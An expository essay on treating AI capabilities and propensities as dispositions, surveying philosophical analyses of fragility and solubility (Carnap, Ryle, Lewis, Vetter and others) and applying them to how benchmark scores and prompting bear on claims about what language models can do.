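# Capabilities and propensities of AI systems as dispositions

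## What a disposition is and what a test score records

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Solubility and elasticity are dispositions too, and many philosophers count human skills and character traits among them. In recent years, some philosophers and some researchers who test AI have argued that the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems are also dispositions. If they are right, the claim that a system can do algebra, or that it tends to flatter its users, is a claim about how it would behave across a range of situations, most of which nobody will ever set up.

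### The glass that never breaks

A wine glass that sits in a cabinet for forty years without chipping is fragile the whole time. A steel cup that sits undamaged beside it is not fragile, so the two differ in a way that a complete record of what they did would not show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), dispositions are puzzling because objects differ on account of behaviour that is merely possible. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called them "ethereal" for that reason.

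Philosophers call the circumstance in which a disposition would show itself its stimulus condition, and the behaviour in which it shows itself its manifestation. For the glass, the stimulus condition is a blow and the manifestation is breaking. The sentence "if someone struck the glass, it would break" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things were different. According to Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), the general mark of a disposition is that its manifestation need not occur, so the disposition persists while nothing happens.

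Everyday disposition words are vague about what triggers the disposition and what counts as manifesting it. "Fragile" leaves open whether the trigger has to be a blow or could also be twisting or shaking, and whether a house of cards that collapses manifests fragility in the same sense as a vase that shatters. Philosophers therefore distinguish a loose word such as "fragile" from a full description such as "disposed to break in response to being struck". "Good at mathematics" is similarly loose. It does not specify which problems, in what form, or how much of the answer has to be right, so anyone testing a system for it must settle those questions first.

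Dispositions are usually contrasted with categorical properties, of which shape is the clearest example. A ball is round now, whatever would happen to it in other circumstances. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file can count them without running the system.

Philosophers have found it hard to separate dispositions precisely from categorical properties. The traditional proposal is that attributing a disposition to something implies a counterfactual about it, while attributing a categorical property does not. Hugh Mellor objected in 1974 that calling something triangular also implies a counterfactual, namely that if someone correctly counted its corners, the result would be three. Elizabeth Prior replied that this holds only if "correctly" guarantees the right result, because we can imagine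 laws of nature under which a faultless method of counting always gives the wrong answer. Sungho Choi later described a triangle whose inner structure would turn it into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle now, though the count would be four. But a glass whose inner structure would make it unbreakable at the first touch is not fragile, Choi argues, so he thinks the distinction survives. Several philosophers disagree, and some hold that all properties, including mass and electric charge, are fundamentally dispositional.

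In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, the fullest statement of the dispositional view of AI, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) take a practical approach to distinguishing dispositions from categorical properties. Their example of a categorical property is the redness of an apple. They concede that redness can also be defined counterfactually, by how a human eye would respond to the apple, but reply that fragility can *only* be defined that way. Shape would have been a better example than colour, since some philosophers analyse colours as dispositions. But they only need the modest point that fragile things such as glasses, china cups and dry twigs have little in common materially, and are alike in that they would break easily if struck or bent.

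### What a test of a language model records

A language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large amount of it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe the model's core as a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score as a candidate to come next. A further procedure turns those scores into probabilities and picks a token, and repeating the process produces a sentence or essay.

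A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives a model. The same question can be asked with many different prompts. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can add 23 and 34 may write "What is 23 + 34?" or ask in words for the sum. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually summarize the result as a single number, such as the percentage correct.

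Voudouris and colleagues imagine a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. At best, if the problems are a fair sample from some larger pool, the score estimates the share of further problems from that pool that the model would answer correctly. This is a small but useful prediction, and it does not extend to problems with a different make-up.

Two models with the same test score can have different dispositions. Suppose five eighths of the problems on a test take five steps or fewer. One model solves all of these and none of the longer ones, while the other solves five eighths of the problems at every length. Both score 62.5%, but on a twelve-step problem, the first will fail and the second will more likely than not succeed.

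A test score records how a system performed on certain items under certain settings, while a capability claim is about how it would perform on other items, or on the same items under other settings. Most disputes about the dispositional account stem from this difference.

A test score depends as much on the settings as on the items. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt, or asking the model to write out its intermediate steps, improves results on many kinds of tasks, and Harding and Sharadin point out that both techniques have become ubiquitous in testing. When a model does better at arithmetic with a second prompt, its parameters have not changed, so it is more natural to say that the second prompt brought out something the first did not than that the model learned arithmetic in between. (If the prompt counts as part of the system, the tester has compared two systems.) Scores are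 still evidence about what a model would do elsewhere, but people disagree about how far that evidence generalizes and what a tester has to add to it.

### Carnap's match

The modern discussion of dispositions began with a failed definition. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Rudolf Carnap, a leading figure among the philosophers who wanted to build the language of science out of observations and formal logic, tried to define "soluble in water". People can't see solubility itself, only that someone puts a thing into water and that it dissolves. Carnap considered the obvious proposal that a thing is soluble if, whenever anyone puts it into water, it dissolves.

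Carnap's counterexample was a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before. The match was never in water and never will be. In the logic he was using, "whenever A happens, B happens" is true if A never happens, because there is no case to make it false. The proposed definition therefore makes the match soluble, along with everything else that is never put in water. If ability were defined the same way, a language model that nobody ever tests would be able to do everything.

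Carnap concluded that no definition in these terms would work, and he offered something weaker, which he called a reduction sentence. In words: if anyone puts a thing into water at some time, then the thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. In symbols, with W(x, t) for "x is put into water at time t", D(x, t) for "x dissolves at time t" and S(x) for "x is soluble":

∀x ∀t [ W(x, t) → ( S(x) ↔ D(x, t) ) ]

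The test condition now comes first, outside the part that gives the meaning of "soluble". The sentence therefore determines whether things are soluble only for things that are put in water. The match is not put in water, so it no longer counts as soluble, but it does not count as insoluble either.

Carnap called this gap a "region of indeterminateness" and showed how further laws could shrink it. If we add the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, the match counts as insoluble, because other pieces of wood have been in water and did not dissolve. But if no sample of a substance has ever been in water, neither "soluble" nor "insoluble" applies to it yet.

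He also noticed that a single reduction sentence of this form is a convention about how to use a word and has no factual content, but that several sentences for the same word together make a factual claim, because their tests might disagree. A physicist can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by the movement of a magnetic needle or by the silver it deposits from a solution, and it is a discovery about the world that these methods agree. Much the same applies to AI. If one benchmark *defines* "reasoning ability", a model's result on it cannot be wrong about the model's reasoning ability. Once there are two benchmarks for the same supposed ability, whether they agree is an open question.

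Unlike Carnap, many philosophers could not accept the gap. Most people would insist that a new compound no one has yet put into water is either soluble or not, and that we don't know which. On Carnap's scheme, there is not yet a fact about whether it is soluble. During the 1950s, philosophers came to agree widely that a logic without any "would" in it cannot capture dispositions, and they turned to counterfactuals. On this view, a soluble thing is one that *would* dissolve if someone put it into water, and the burnt match would not have dissolved.

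### Ryle's clown and Chomsky's distinction

Meanwhile, Ryle (1949) had extended the idea from sugar and glass to minds. In *The Concept of Mind*, he argued that a skill is "a disposition, or complex of dispositions". A clown trips and tumbles on purpose, for example, but a clumsy man may trip in the same way, and a camera would record no difference. Ryle denied that the difference is a second, hidden performance inside the clown's head. A camera cannot record the clown's skill because a skill is not an event.

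Ryle concluded that a single correct performance does not show whether the performer has a skill, because it can happen with or without the skill. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises from which this follows, but nobody calls the parrot logical. Two boys may give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by working it out and the other by rote while thinking about cricket. A beginner who has never heard the rules of chess may make a legal move with his knight by accident. To tell whether the skill is present, one has to find out what the parrot or the boy would do with a different problem.

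The dispositional account of AI departs from Ryle on causation. Alvarez (2014) explains in *Ryle on motives and dispositions* that Ryle wanted to show that dispositional concepts are ill-suited to be hidden causes of behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues cite him as a forerunner, but they require something in the system to combine with something in its situation to cause the behaviour. They do not require a tester to know what the something in the system is.

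The simplest way to tie dispositions to counterfactuals is to say that a thing is disposed to do something in a given condition if and only if it would do it in that condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle, Goodman in 1954 and the logician W. V. O. Quine in 1960 all accepted this account. Later counterexamples have made it hard to keep in this simple form. Goodman also saw the puzzle as part of the larger problem of what justifies inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Testers face the same problem when they use benchmark results to draw conclusions about cases they haven't tested.

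In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence in a language from performance, which is what the speaker produces on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin credit the distinction to him and apply it beyond language. They imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes if the room is badly lit or he is distracted, but he still has the ability. A tester could therefore miss an ability that Kevin has, or credit Ryle's parrot with one that it lacks. Chomsky's distinction does not by itself make competence a disposition, though. Someone could accept it and hold that competence is a store of knowledge, or some structure in the head, that explains what a person would do but is not the same thing as being disposed to do it.

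### The idea in AI evaluation, and its vocabulary

Harding and Sharadin applied this line of thought to testing AI systems in 2024. They proposed that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". They use "tried" in a technical sense that does not require the model to have a will. In 2026 Voudouris and colleagues argued that both the capabilities and the propensities of AI systems are dispositions, and that measuring one means mapping how the probability of a behaviour changes with features of the situation.

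Voudouris and colleagues say that AI researchers use "capability", "ability", "skill" and "propensity" interchangeably and confuse all of them with observed performance. Philosophers are not much stricter. Mumford lists "capacity", "ability" and "propensity" as ways to convey a single idea, which John Locke called "power". The terms need fixed meanings, and the ones used below stay close to those of Voudouris and colleagues.

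*Performance* is what a system did when someone observed it. On the dispositional account, a *capability* is a disposition to succeed at something, and its strength shows in how success changes as the task gets harder. "Ability" means the same, and "skill" is best kept for people. A *propensity*, on the same account, is a disposition to behave in some way that varies with incentives. Incentives are features of a situation that make a behaviour more or less favoured without making it harder or easier to carry out. *Context* is everything outside the system that can affect what it does, from the wording of the task to signs that someone is watching. The definitions of capability and propensity are specific to the dispositional account, since a critic can agree that models have capabilities but deny that capabilities are dispositions.

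People ordinarily conflate capability and propensity, and many tests don't separate them. Suppose testers try a thousand times to get a model to give instructions for making explosives, and it never does. The count would be zero whether the model lacked the capability because it didn't know how to make explosives, or knew how but had a propensity to refuse.

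## Why "it would if tested" does not define a disposition

Ryle, Goodman and Quine accepted a counterfactual account of dispositions that philosophers now call the simple conditional analysis. On this account, a thing x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C came about.

"If and only if" means both that anything with the disposition would do M in C and that anything that would do M in C has the disposition. Philosophers have found counterexamples to both claims, and every attempt to repair the analysis has to account for the same few odd cases.

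### A wire, a glass and a styrofoam dish

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994, after it had been folklore for years, according to David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Call a wire "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin attaches a device, the electro-fink, to a dead wire. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, but while untouched it is dead. The conditional can thus be true of something that lacks the disposition.

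Martin's device also has a reverse cycle, which makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it. Before it is touched, the wire has the disposition but the conditional is false, so "it is disposed to" does not guarantee "it would". Philosophers use the term "fink" for anything that gives or removes a disposition at the moment its stimulus condition arises.

A reverse-cycle fink can take time to work and still prevent a disposition from manifesting because, as Lewis points out, many manifestations also take time. Suppose the wire is disposed to deliver enough current for long enough to electrocute someone. The fink can then be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker, which cuts the process off partway. This answers the objection that the device would have to work instantly, through a kind of causation nobody has ever seen, because any delay would let some current flow and make the conditional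 true after all.

Mark Johnston in 1992 and Alexander Bird in 1998 described a different kind of case. Someone packs a fragile glass in protective material. It would not break if struck, but most people would say it is still fragile, which is why it needed the packing. As with the circuit-breaker, the disposition is present and the conditional is false. But the circuit-breaker removes the wire's disposition, while the packing leaves the glass unchanged and blocks the process that leads from a blow to a break. Johnston calls such a thing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote, after the example of a poison that someone swallows together with its remedy.

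Lewis adds a third character, the Hater of Styrofoam, whom he credits to Daniel Nolan. When a styrofoam dish is struck, it makes a distinctive sound, and the Hater, who is within earshot, comes running and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, though it is not fragile. As with the dead wire, the conditional is true without the disposition, but here the object never acquires the disposition, even for a moment, which makes the Hater a mimic.

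Cases like these whimsical examples are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people routinely pack valuable and very fragile things. People who test AI systems encounter counterparts of all three kinds of case.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought that Martin had refuted the simple analysis and that a slightly less simple one would do. He imagines a sorcerer who takes a liking to one glass from a production line and resolves to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable if anyone ever strikes it. So far he has done nothing to it, and it is exactly like the others. Lewis concludes that it must be as fragile as they are, because things with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. (Some philosophers deny that this holds for all dispositions.)

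His reformed analysis defines a disposition in terms of an intrinsic property, which is a property a thing has because of what it is like in itself, whatever its surroundings. In a simplified form, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if s happened and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.

The full version adds that s and B must be a *complete* cause as far as the object's intrinsic properties are concerned. Lewis needed this clause to handle a subtler fink. Suppose a glass needs two properties, B and B′, to break when struck. It has only B, but a blow would instantly give it B′. B would then be part of the cause of the breaking, so without the clause the glass would count as fragile before the blow, when it has only one of the two properties that fragility requires.

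The analysis classifies both wires correctly. The live wire on the reverse cycle has a property, such as having free electrons, that would make it conduct if it kept that property while a conductor touched it. The dead wire has no such property until the conductor arrives, so the analysis counts it as dead.

The analysis does less well with the glass and the dish. If struck, the packed glass would keep its whole molecular structure and still not break, so the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that produces the sound, and the sound would lead to the dish's destruction, so the dish counts as disposed to break when struck.

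Lewis thought these cases concern the meaning of particular words and teach us nothing about dispositions in general, so he did not regard them as failures. "Poisonous" means roughly "disposed to kill if swallowed", and more exactly "disposed to kill if swallowed without an antidote". "Fragile" means disposed to break through a certain direct and standard process, which involves no Hater. He adds that other words allow a less direct process. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by disabling the body's defences, which leaves the patient to die of other infections.

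This is reasonable as an account of how we use the words, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about the sorcerer. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, it differs in that disposition from an unpacked glass off the same production line. Lewis's argument against the simple analysis relied on the principle that two such glasses cannot differ in their dispositions.

Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, tries to handle masks and mimics within the conditional analysis. He asks what would happen if the stimulus and the intrinsic property were connected only by jointly producing the response. This restriction rules out finks as effectively as Lewis's clause does, and Schlosser argues that a similar restriction on the link between stimulus and response handles masks and mimics. One of his test cases is an iron pot with a grenade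 attached, which a blow would shatter only by setting off the grenade.

### Has the packed glass lost a disposition?

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen keep the simple analysis and revise the verdicts on the cases. They say the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break *when struck without packing*, and it would break if struck without packing. Choi also holds that a dish near the Hater really is disposed to break when struck.

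On this view, the conditional and the disposition agree in all the cases for a single reason, whereas Lewis needs separate devices for finks, masks and mimics. The drawback is that putting padding around a glass changes what the glass is disposed to do. Likewise, attaching a machine to a dead wire makes the wire live before the machine has done anything.

In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek distinguishes ordinary words such as "fragile" from the explicit formula "disposed to M when C". He thinks finks refute the conditional analysis of the ordinary words but not of the formula. This explains why Choi's verdicts are easier to accept about "the disposition to break when struck" than about fragility. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek argues that a different kind of counterexample, which he calls "minkish", defeats the simple analysis even for the formula.

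Another defence adds a clause about normal circumstances, so that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck *under standard conditions*. This gives the right answer in every case if packing, circuit-breakers and Haters are all non-standard, but it depends on what "standard" means. It can't mean "usual", since a valuable vase in transit is usually packed. It also can't mean "with nothing present that would stop the breaking", because then the analysis would amount only to the claim that the thing would break unless it didn't, which is also true of an anvil. Martin, Bird and several others have objected that the clause is empty in this way.

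Martin also warned that spelling the clause out would make it circular, because we want to hold the glass's dispositions constant. Lewis considered holding its intrinsic character constant instead. This avoids the circularity but is too strict, because a glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same through a blow would not bend or vibrate, and so would not break. Hugh Mellor and Jesse Steinberg think the threat of emptiness is harmless, and Choi, among others, has tried to define the standard conditions in a way that avoids it.

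A third option is to drop the word "standard" and spell out the conditions. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter discusses one such conditional: the object would break if dropped from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness, through air of a stated density. But a single precise condition can give the wrong result. A sturdy concrete block might shatter only if it lands on one particular corner at a certain angle and with a certain force. If the condition happens to describe that landing, the block counts as fragile. Similarly, a crystal glass with one unusually strong spot could count as not fragile if the condition describes a landing on that spot.

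### Counting cases

The block with the weak corner comes from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who argue in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that conditional analyses have five further problems, even when revised to avoid finks and masks. One is that dispositions come in degrees. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, but a conditional is either true or false. Another is that some dispositions have no particular trigger. A talkative man talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so there is no specific condition to put after the "if".

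Their proposal replaces the single conditional with many. A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where a C-case is one fully specific way for C to happen. One thing is more disposed to M than another if it would M in a greater proportion of C-cases.

The account handles the earlier examples without special clauses. Most ways of striking a glass involve no packing, so the packed glass breaks in plenty of striking cases and is fragile. Most ways of touching a dead wire involve no electro-fink, so the wire does not count as live. Few of the possible blows to a styrofoam dish happen near the Hater, so the dish does not count as fragile. The concrete block does not count as fragile either, since it breaks in very few of its landings.

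The result now depends on which cases are on the list and how much each one counts. Suppose there are two glasses, one with a thin rim and the other with a thin stem, and the list has ten blows, six to the rim and four to the stem.

| Cases | Thin-rimmed glass breaks in | Thin-stemmed glass breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 6 blows to the rim | 5 | 1 |
| 4 blows to the stem | 1 | 4 |
| All 10, each counted once | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
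| Each stem blow counted three times | 8 of 18 (44%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

With equal weights, the thin-rimmed glass is more fragile. If each stem blow counts three times, the thin-stemmed glass is more fragile by a wide margin, though neither glass has changed. Let w be the share of the total weight given to stem blows. The weighted proportion of cases in which the glass breaks is (5/6)(1 − w) + (1/4)w for the thin-rimmed glass and (1/6)(1 − w) + w for the thin-stemmed glass. These are equal when w = 8/17, or about 47%, so the thin-stemmed glass is more fragile only when stem blows get more than that share of the weight.

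Equal weights are not neutral, because how finely the cases are divided affects how much each kind of case counts. Suppose whoever wrote the list had recorded each stem blow at three slightly different angles, with the same result each time. The list would then have twelve stem blows and six rim blows, and a plain count would give the same 44% and 72%.

Including every possible case doesn't avoid the decision either. There are infinitely many cases, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most of the infinite sets that the account has to compare are the same size in the mathematical sense. To get a proportion, we have to choose a way of measuring them. Suppose a glass breaks under any blow with a force of 10 newtons or more, and consider blows from 1 to 100 newtons. If equal intervals of force count equally, the glass breaks in 91% of cases. If each doubling of the force counts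 equally, it breaks in 50%.

Some comparisons do not depend on how the cases are weighted. If one glass breaks in every case where another does, and in some others too, it is more fragile under any weighting that gives those extra cases some weight. That may be why nobody argues about whether the champagne glass is more fragile than the tumbler. Disputes arise over pairs like the two in the table, each of which survives blows that would break the other.

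The weights matter even for the packed glass. A case's weight is supposed to depend partly on how close the case is to the actual situation. If closeness counts for a great deal, the cases that matter most for a glass always kept in a padded museum crate will all include the padding. The glass would break in hardly any of them, so it would not count as fragile. The account therefore solves the problem of masks only if it does not give too much weight to the object's own surroundings.

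A defender could call this flexibility a virtue, since ordinary speech varies in the same way. "Fragile" means something different in aeronautics than in a kitchen, and a removal firm and a dishwasher manufacturer may have good reason to rank the same two glasses differently. But then the weights come from the speaker's purposes, and the account gives no rule for getting from a purpose to a set of weights.

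The word "suitable" causes a similar difficulty. A typical fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases in which it is dropped, while Manley and Wasserman describe a man who is disposed to turn violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. If fragility is the disposition to break in any situation, not just when dropped, the figure may be under 1%, because in most situations, such as standing in a cupboard, a glass is undisturbed. Vetter asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. If it can be nearly anything, "suitable" means little more than "whichever proportion makes the ascription true".

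She also found that the account still relied too heavily on conditionals. Suppose a plate has a 1% chance of surviving however it is dropped. On the standard reading, "it would break if dropped in this way" is true only if the plate breaks in *all* the most similar possible situations in which it is dropped that way. In some of those it survives, so the conditional is false for every way of dropping it. The account therefore implies that the plate is not fragile at all, even though it breaks 99 times in 100. Her remedy is to make each case specific enough to include the outcome. Each case becomes a whole possible history of the world, seen from the plate's position at a certain time, and we count the histories in which the plate breaks. This deals with chance, but it means that entire histories now need weights.

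### Dispositions with many triggers

Each of these examples used a single stimulus, but most ordinary dispositions have many. A glass may break when someone hits it with a spoon or drops it, or when a soprano sings at it, and an old chair may split when the room gets colder. Most metaphysicians accept such dispositions, which they call multi-track, though E. J. Lowe denied that they exist. The word "poisonous", however, can stand for the disposition to poison people or the disposition to poison birds. These are different dispositions, so the word's two uses do not show that being poisonous is multi-track.

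Vetter (2013) argues in *Multi-track dispositions* that no single conditional can define a disposition such as fragility, even if we set finks and masks aside. The conditional would have to be true of everything that has the disposition and cover every occasion on which the disposition shows itself. "It would break if hit with a hammer" may be true of all fragile things, but it doesn't cover a glass that breaks when hit with a spoon. If we define "stressed" to include every possible trigger, "It would break if stressed" covers all the right breakings, but it is false of a fragile vase that survives a change of temperature and would shatter easily if struck.

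The same thing happens with one kind of trigger, because blows come in different strengths. Vetter describes a vase called Ming, which breaks if struck with a force of 5 newtons or more, a more delicate one called Meissen, which needs only 1 newton, and a sturdier one called Amphora, which survives a blow of exactly 5. All three are fragile by the standards of an ordinary conversation. She then tries to find one threshold for all of them:

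- "It would break if struck with at least 1 newton" is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2 newtons.
- "It would break if struck with at least 5 newtons" is false of Amphora. It also fails to cover what happens when Meissen breaks under a blow of 2 newtons, which is surely a display of its fragility.
- "It would break if struck with at least 10 newtons" is true of all three, but when Ming breaks under 8 newtons, that no longer counts as showing its fragility.

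Specifying an upper limit or a range of forces does not solve the problem either. Vetter concludes that, because force varies continuously, even the disposition to break when struck corresponds to infinitely many conditionals. Only an artificial disposition, such as the disposition to break when struck with exactly 8.35 newtons, could correspond to just one.

A function can often summarize an infinite list. For Ming, the function gives "breaks" for forces of 5 newtons or more and "survives" for smaller forces. Physics treats electric charge similarly. An electron is disposed to undergo a different force at each distance from another charge, and one law covers every case. But even with a function for each vase, we still don't know which functions belong to fragile things.

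Vetter makes a more radical change and drops the stimulus from the definition. On her view a disposition is identified by its manifestation alone, so to be fragile is to be able to break. Words like "soluble" and "fragile" give this view some support, because they name what a thing may do but not what would make it do it. The talkative man is no longer a special case, and the packed glass still counts as fragile because it can break, for instance after someone unpacks it.

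But steel beams and styrofoam dishes can also break. To distinguish them from glasses, Vetter has to bring back degrees. On her view, a thing is fragile if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases, including cases in which nothing strikes it. She therefore faces the weighting problem too, over a much wider range of cases. She also acknowledges that her view has to account for people who are "disposed to sneeze when near flowers", where the condition is plainly part of what we mean. It must also explain how we can use the belief that something is fragile to work out what to avoid doing to it. She suggests that we combine the belief with what we already know about the usual causes of breaking.

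### Probabilities under intervention

In *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, Gebharter and Fischer (2019) replace the conditional with a claim about causes. A causal Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It lets us distinguish the probability of an outcome when we *observe* that something is so from its probability when we *make* it so. For example, boxes labelled "fragile" may contain more broken things than other boxes, but putting the label on a box doesn't break its contents. The notation do(x) means that someone sets a variable to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

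In outline, things of a certain kind are disposed to show manifestation y under stimulus x if and only if there is some context c in which

P(y | do(x, c)) > P(y | do(c)).

In words, there are some background conditions under which bringing about the stimulus makes the manifestation more likely. The diagram must correctly represent the actual causal structure, and if the stimulus has several parts, each must contribute. The manifestation need not be certain, so chancy dispositions need no separate treatment.

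The main example is a sugar cube in plastic wrap. Putting the wrapped cube into water doesn't change the probability that it dissolves, while putting an unwrapped one into water raises it. The definition requires only that the stimulus make a difference in *some* context, so the wrapped cube is soluble too. The fragile glass with a support inside it counts as fragile for the same reason. Different conditionals can therefore be true of things with the same disposition, depending on their surroundings, which no version of the simple analysis allowed.

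The verdicts on the other cases are harder to accept. Striking the styrofoam dish makes the Hater break it, so a blow raises the probability of breaking. Gebharter and Fischer accept that styrofoam is fragile if struck, and that this fragility shows only when something unusual is present. They also hold that the dead wire was conductive all along and that finks are a kind of mask. By the same reasoning, a rubber ball is always both elastic and fragile, but shows its fragility only when deep-frozen.

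They do find a true mimic in a concrete block that somebody hits with a sledgehammer just as it lands. They assume that dropping the block plays no part in its breaking in any context, so the block is not fragile if dropped. But this assumption fails for Manley and Wasserman's block with the weak corner. In a context that specifies the right angle and force, dropping that block does make it more likely to break. The definition requires only one such context, so the block has the disposition to break when dropped. Because a single context is enough, wrapped sugar still counts as soluble and packed glasses as fragile, but most things also get many dispositions that nobody would ordinarily ascribe to them.

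The definition applies to kinds of things, such as porcelain objects, and applies to an individual cup only as a member of its kind. *Natural Kinds And Dispositions* (Rooij and Schulz, 2021) also combines kinds with causal models. It starts from Quine's suggestion that a thing has a disposition if things of its natural kind show the manifestation M, and explains this by a causal relation between the kind and M. It treats "things of this kind do M" as a generic statement like "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't bark.

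Gebharter and Fischer can answer the complaint about the block by appealing to degrees. They say that thin glass is more fragile than thick glass because P(breaks | do(struck)) is higher for thin glass. For the block with the weak corner, the probability of breaking when dropped would be tiny. But that probability is an average over everything the intervention leaves open, including the angle of the blow and whether there is any packing. Manley and Wasserman left the weights in this average to the speaker, but here they come from how often each possibility actually occurs. So a kind of glass that people nearly always pack would have a low degree of fragility, even if every such glass would shatter at a touch once unpacked. Setting "unpacked" by intervention corrects this, but somebody still has to decide which conditions to set and which to leave as they are.

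## When a model counts as able to do something

Philosophers have analysed human abilities with the same kind of conditional they tried for fragility. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore suggested that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to language models. They want an analysis that helps testers settle claims such as "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam", and they don't claim to know the right analysis of "can" for people, on which there is no consensus.

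Harding and Sharadin have general claims in mind. "Jian can hit a home run" is general, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" concerns a single occasion. To test a general claim, a tester first has to decide which questions to ask and what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, the questions are pairs of numbers, and success is giving the right sum. For Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, each question is a vase. If the tester hands him Yuan dynasty vases instead, his answers are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Harding and Sharadin hold these choices fixed and ask what else a capability requires.

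### Luck, bad light and memory

The crudest test would be to ask the model one question under one set of conditions, and conclude that it has the capability if it answers correctly and lacks it if it answers incorrectly.

A model may give a right answer by luck, just as Ryle's beginner made a legal move at chess. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any text that a language model produces, though with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a given ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Nobody would conclude that UNIFORM can do algebra, so a capability requires reliable success across a range of questions. How reliable the model must be depends on the capability. For something harmful, such as producing hate speech, a single success in any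 situation may be enough to worry about.

A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because Kevin may be in a badly lit room. For a language model, the background conditions include the prompt, the procedure that picks tokens and the way the software divides text into tokens, all of which Harding and Sharadin count as outside the model. Researchers have significantly improved results on a set of abstract puzzles just by dividing the text differently. "Jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, can bring out answers that the same model doesn't normally give. An account of capabilities must therefore allow that a model can have a capability even in conditions where it doesn't show it.

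Reliability and the allowance for bad conditions together suggest a definition that Harding and Sharadin call orthodox. They think most people who test models assume it:

> A model is able to do a task if and only if it would reliably succeed across the range of questions under at least one set of background conditions.

Harding and Sharadin reject this definition because reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the vases before and memorized which ones are forgeries. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way he reliably gets the answers right, but he can't detect forgeries, because his method could fail on other vases. If he had memorized every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would say he has the ability. Language models train on so much text that they may have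 seen the test questions, and some models have been documented succeeding by memory or by a shortcut.

Harding and Sharadin distinguish two senses of "can" to answer the objection that it may seem odd to deny that a model can do what it has just done. In one sense, "can" means only that the circumstances allow something to happen, and UNIFORM can write a sonnet in that sense. Testers who want to know about a model's capabilities are asking about the other sense.

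### Adding "if it tried"

Harding and Sharadin keep the orthodox definition and insert a condition:

A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

For short, they say that the model "tries" when its output has this explanation. We can explain a thermostat's behaviour by the temperature it is set to maintain without supposing that it wants anything, and their notion of trying assumes about as little. An explanation of this kind is good if it correctly predicts what would have happened in different circumstances, so a tester can check it by changing the circumstances.

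In a two-part behavioural test, the model's output should change when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter to the task.

Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester changes 23 to 24, and it should be 57 again when the tester restores the 23 and asks for "the sum of 23 and 34".

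Now suppose the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57." The model again answers 57, which is the right sum, but when the tester changes 23 to 24, the answer is still 57. The better explanation is that the model repeats the number in the instruction. The tester can check this by changing that number and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

In another version, the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. The second part of the test matters here because the answer will probably change when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". If the model picks evenly from the eleven whole numbers, it still has a 9% chance of giving 57 again. With two rewordings, the chance of getting 57 both times falls below 1%, so a tester should use several.

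A model can pass the test for trying and still give wrong answers. If it always gives one more than the right sum, it counts as trying to add and failing, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. The account must allow for such failures, because if trying guaranteed success, every model would count as able to do everything.

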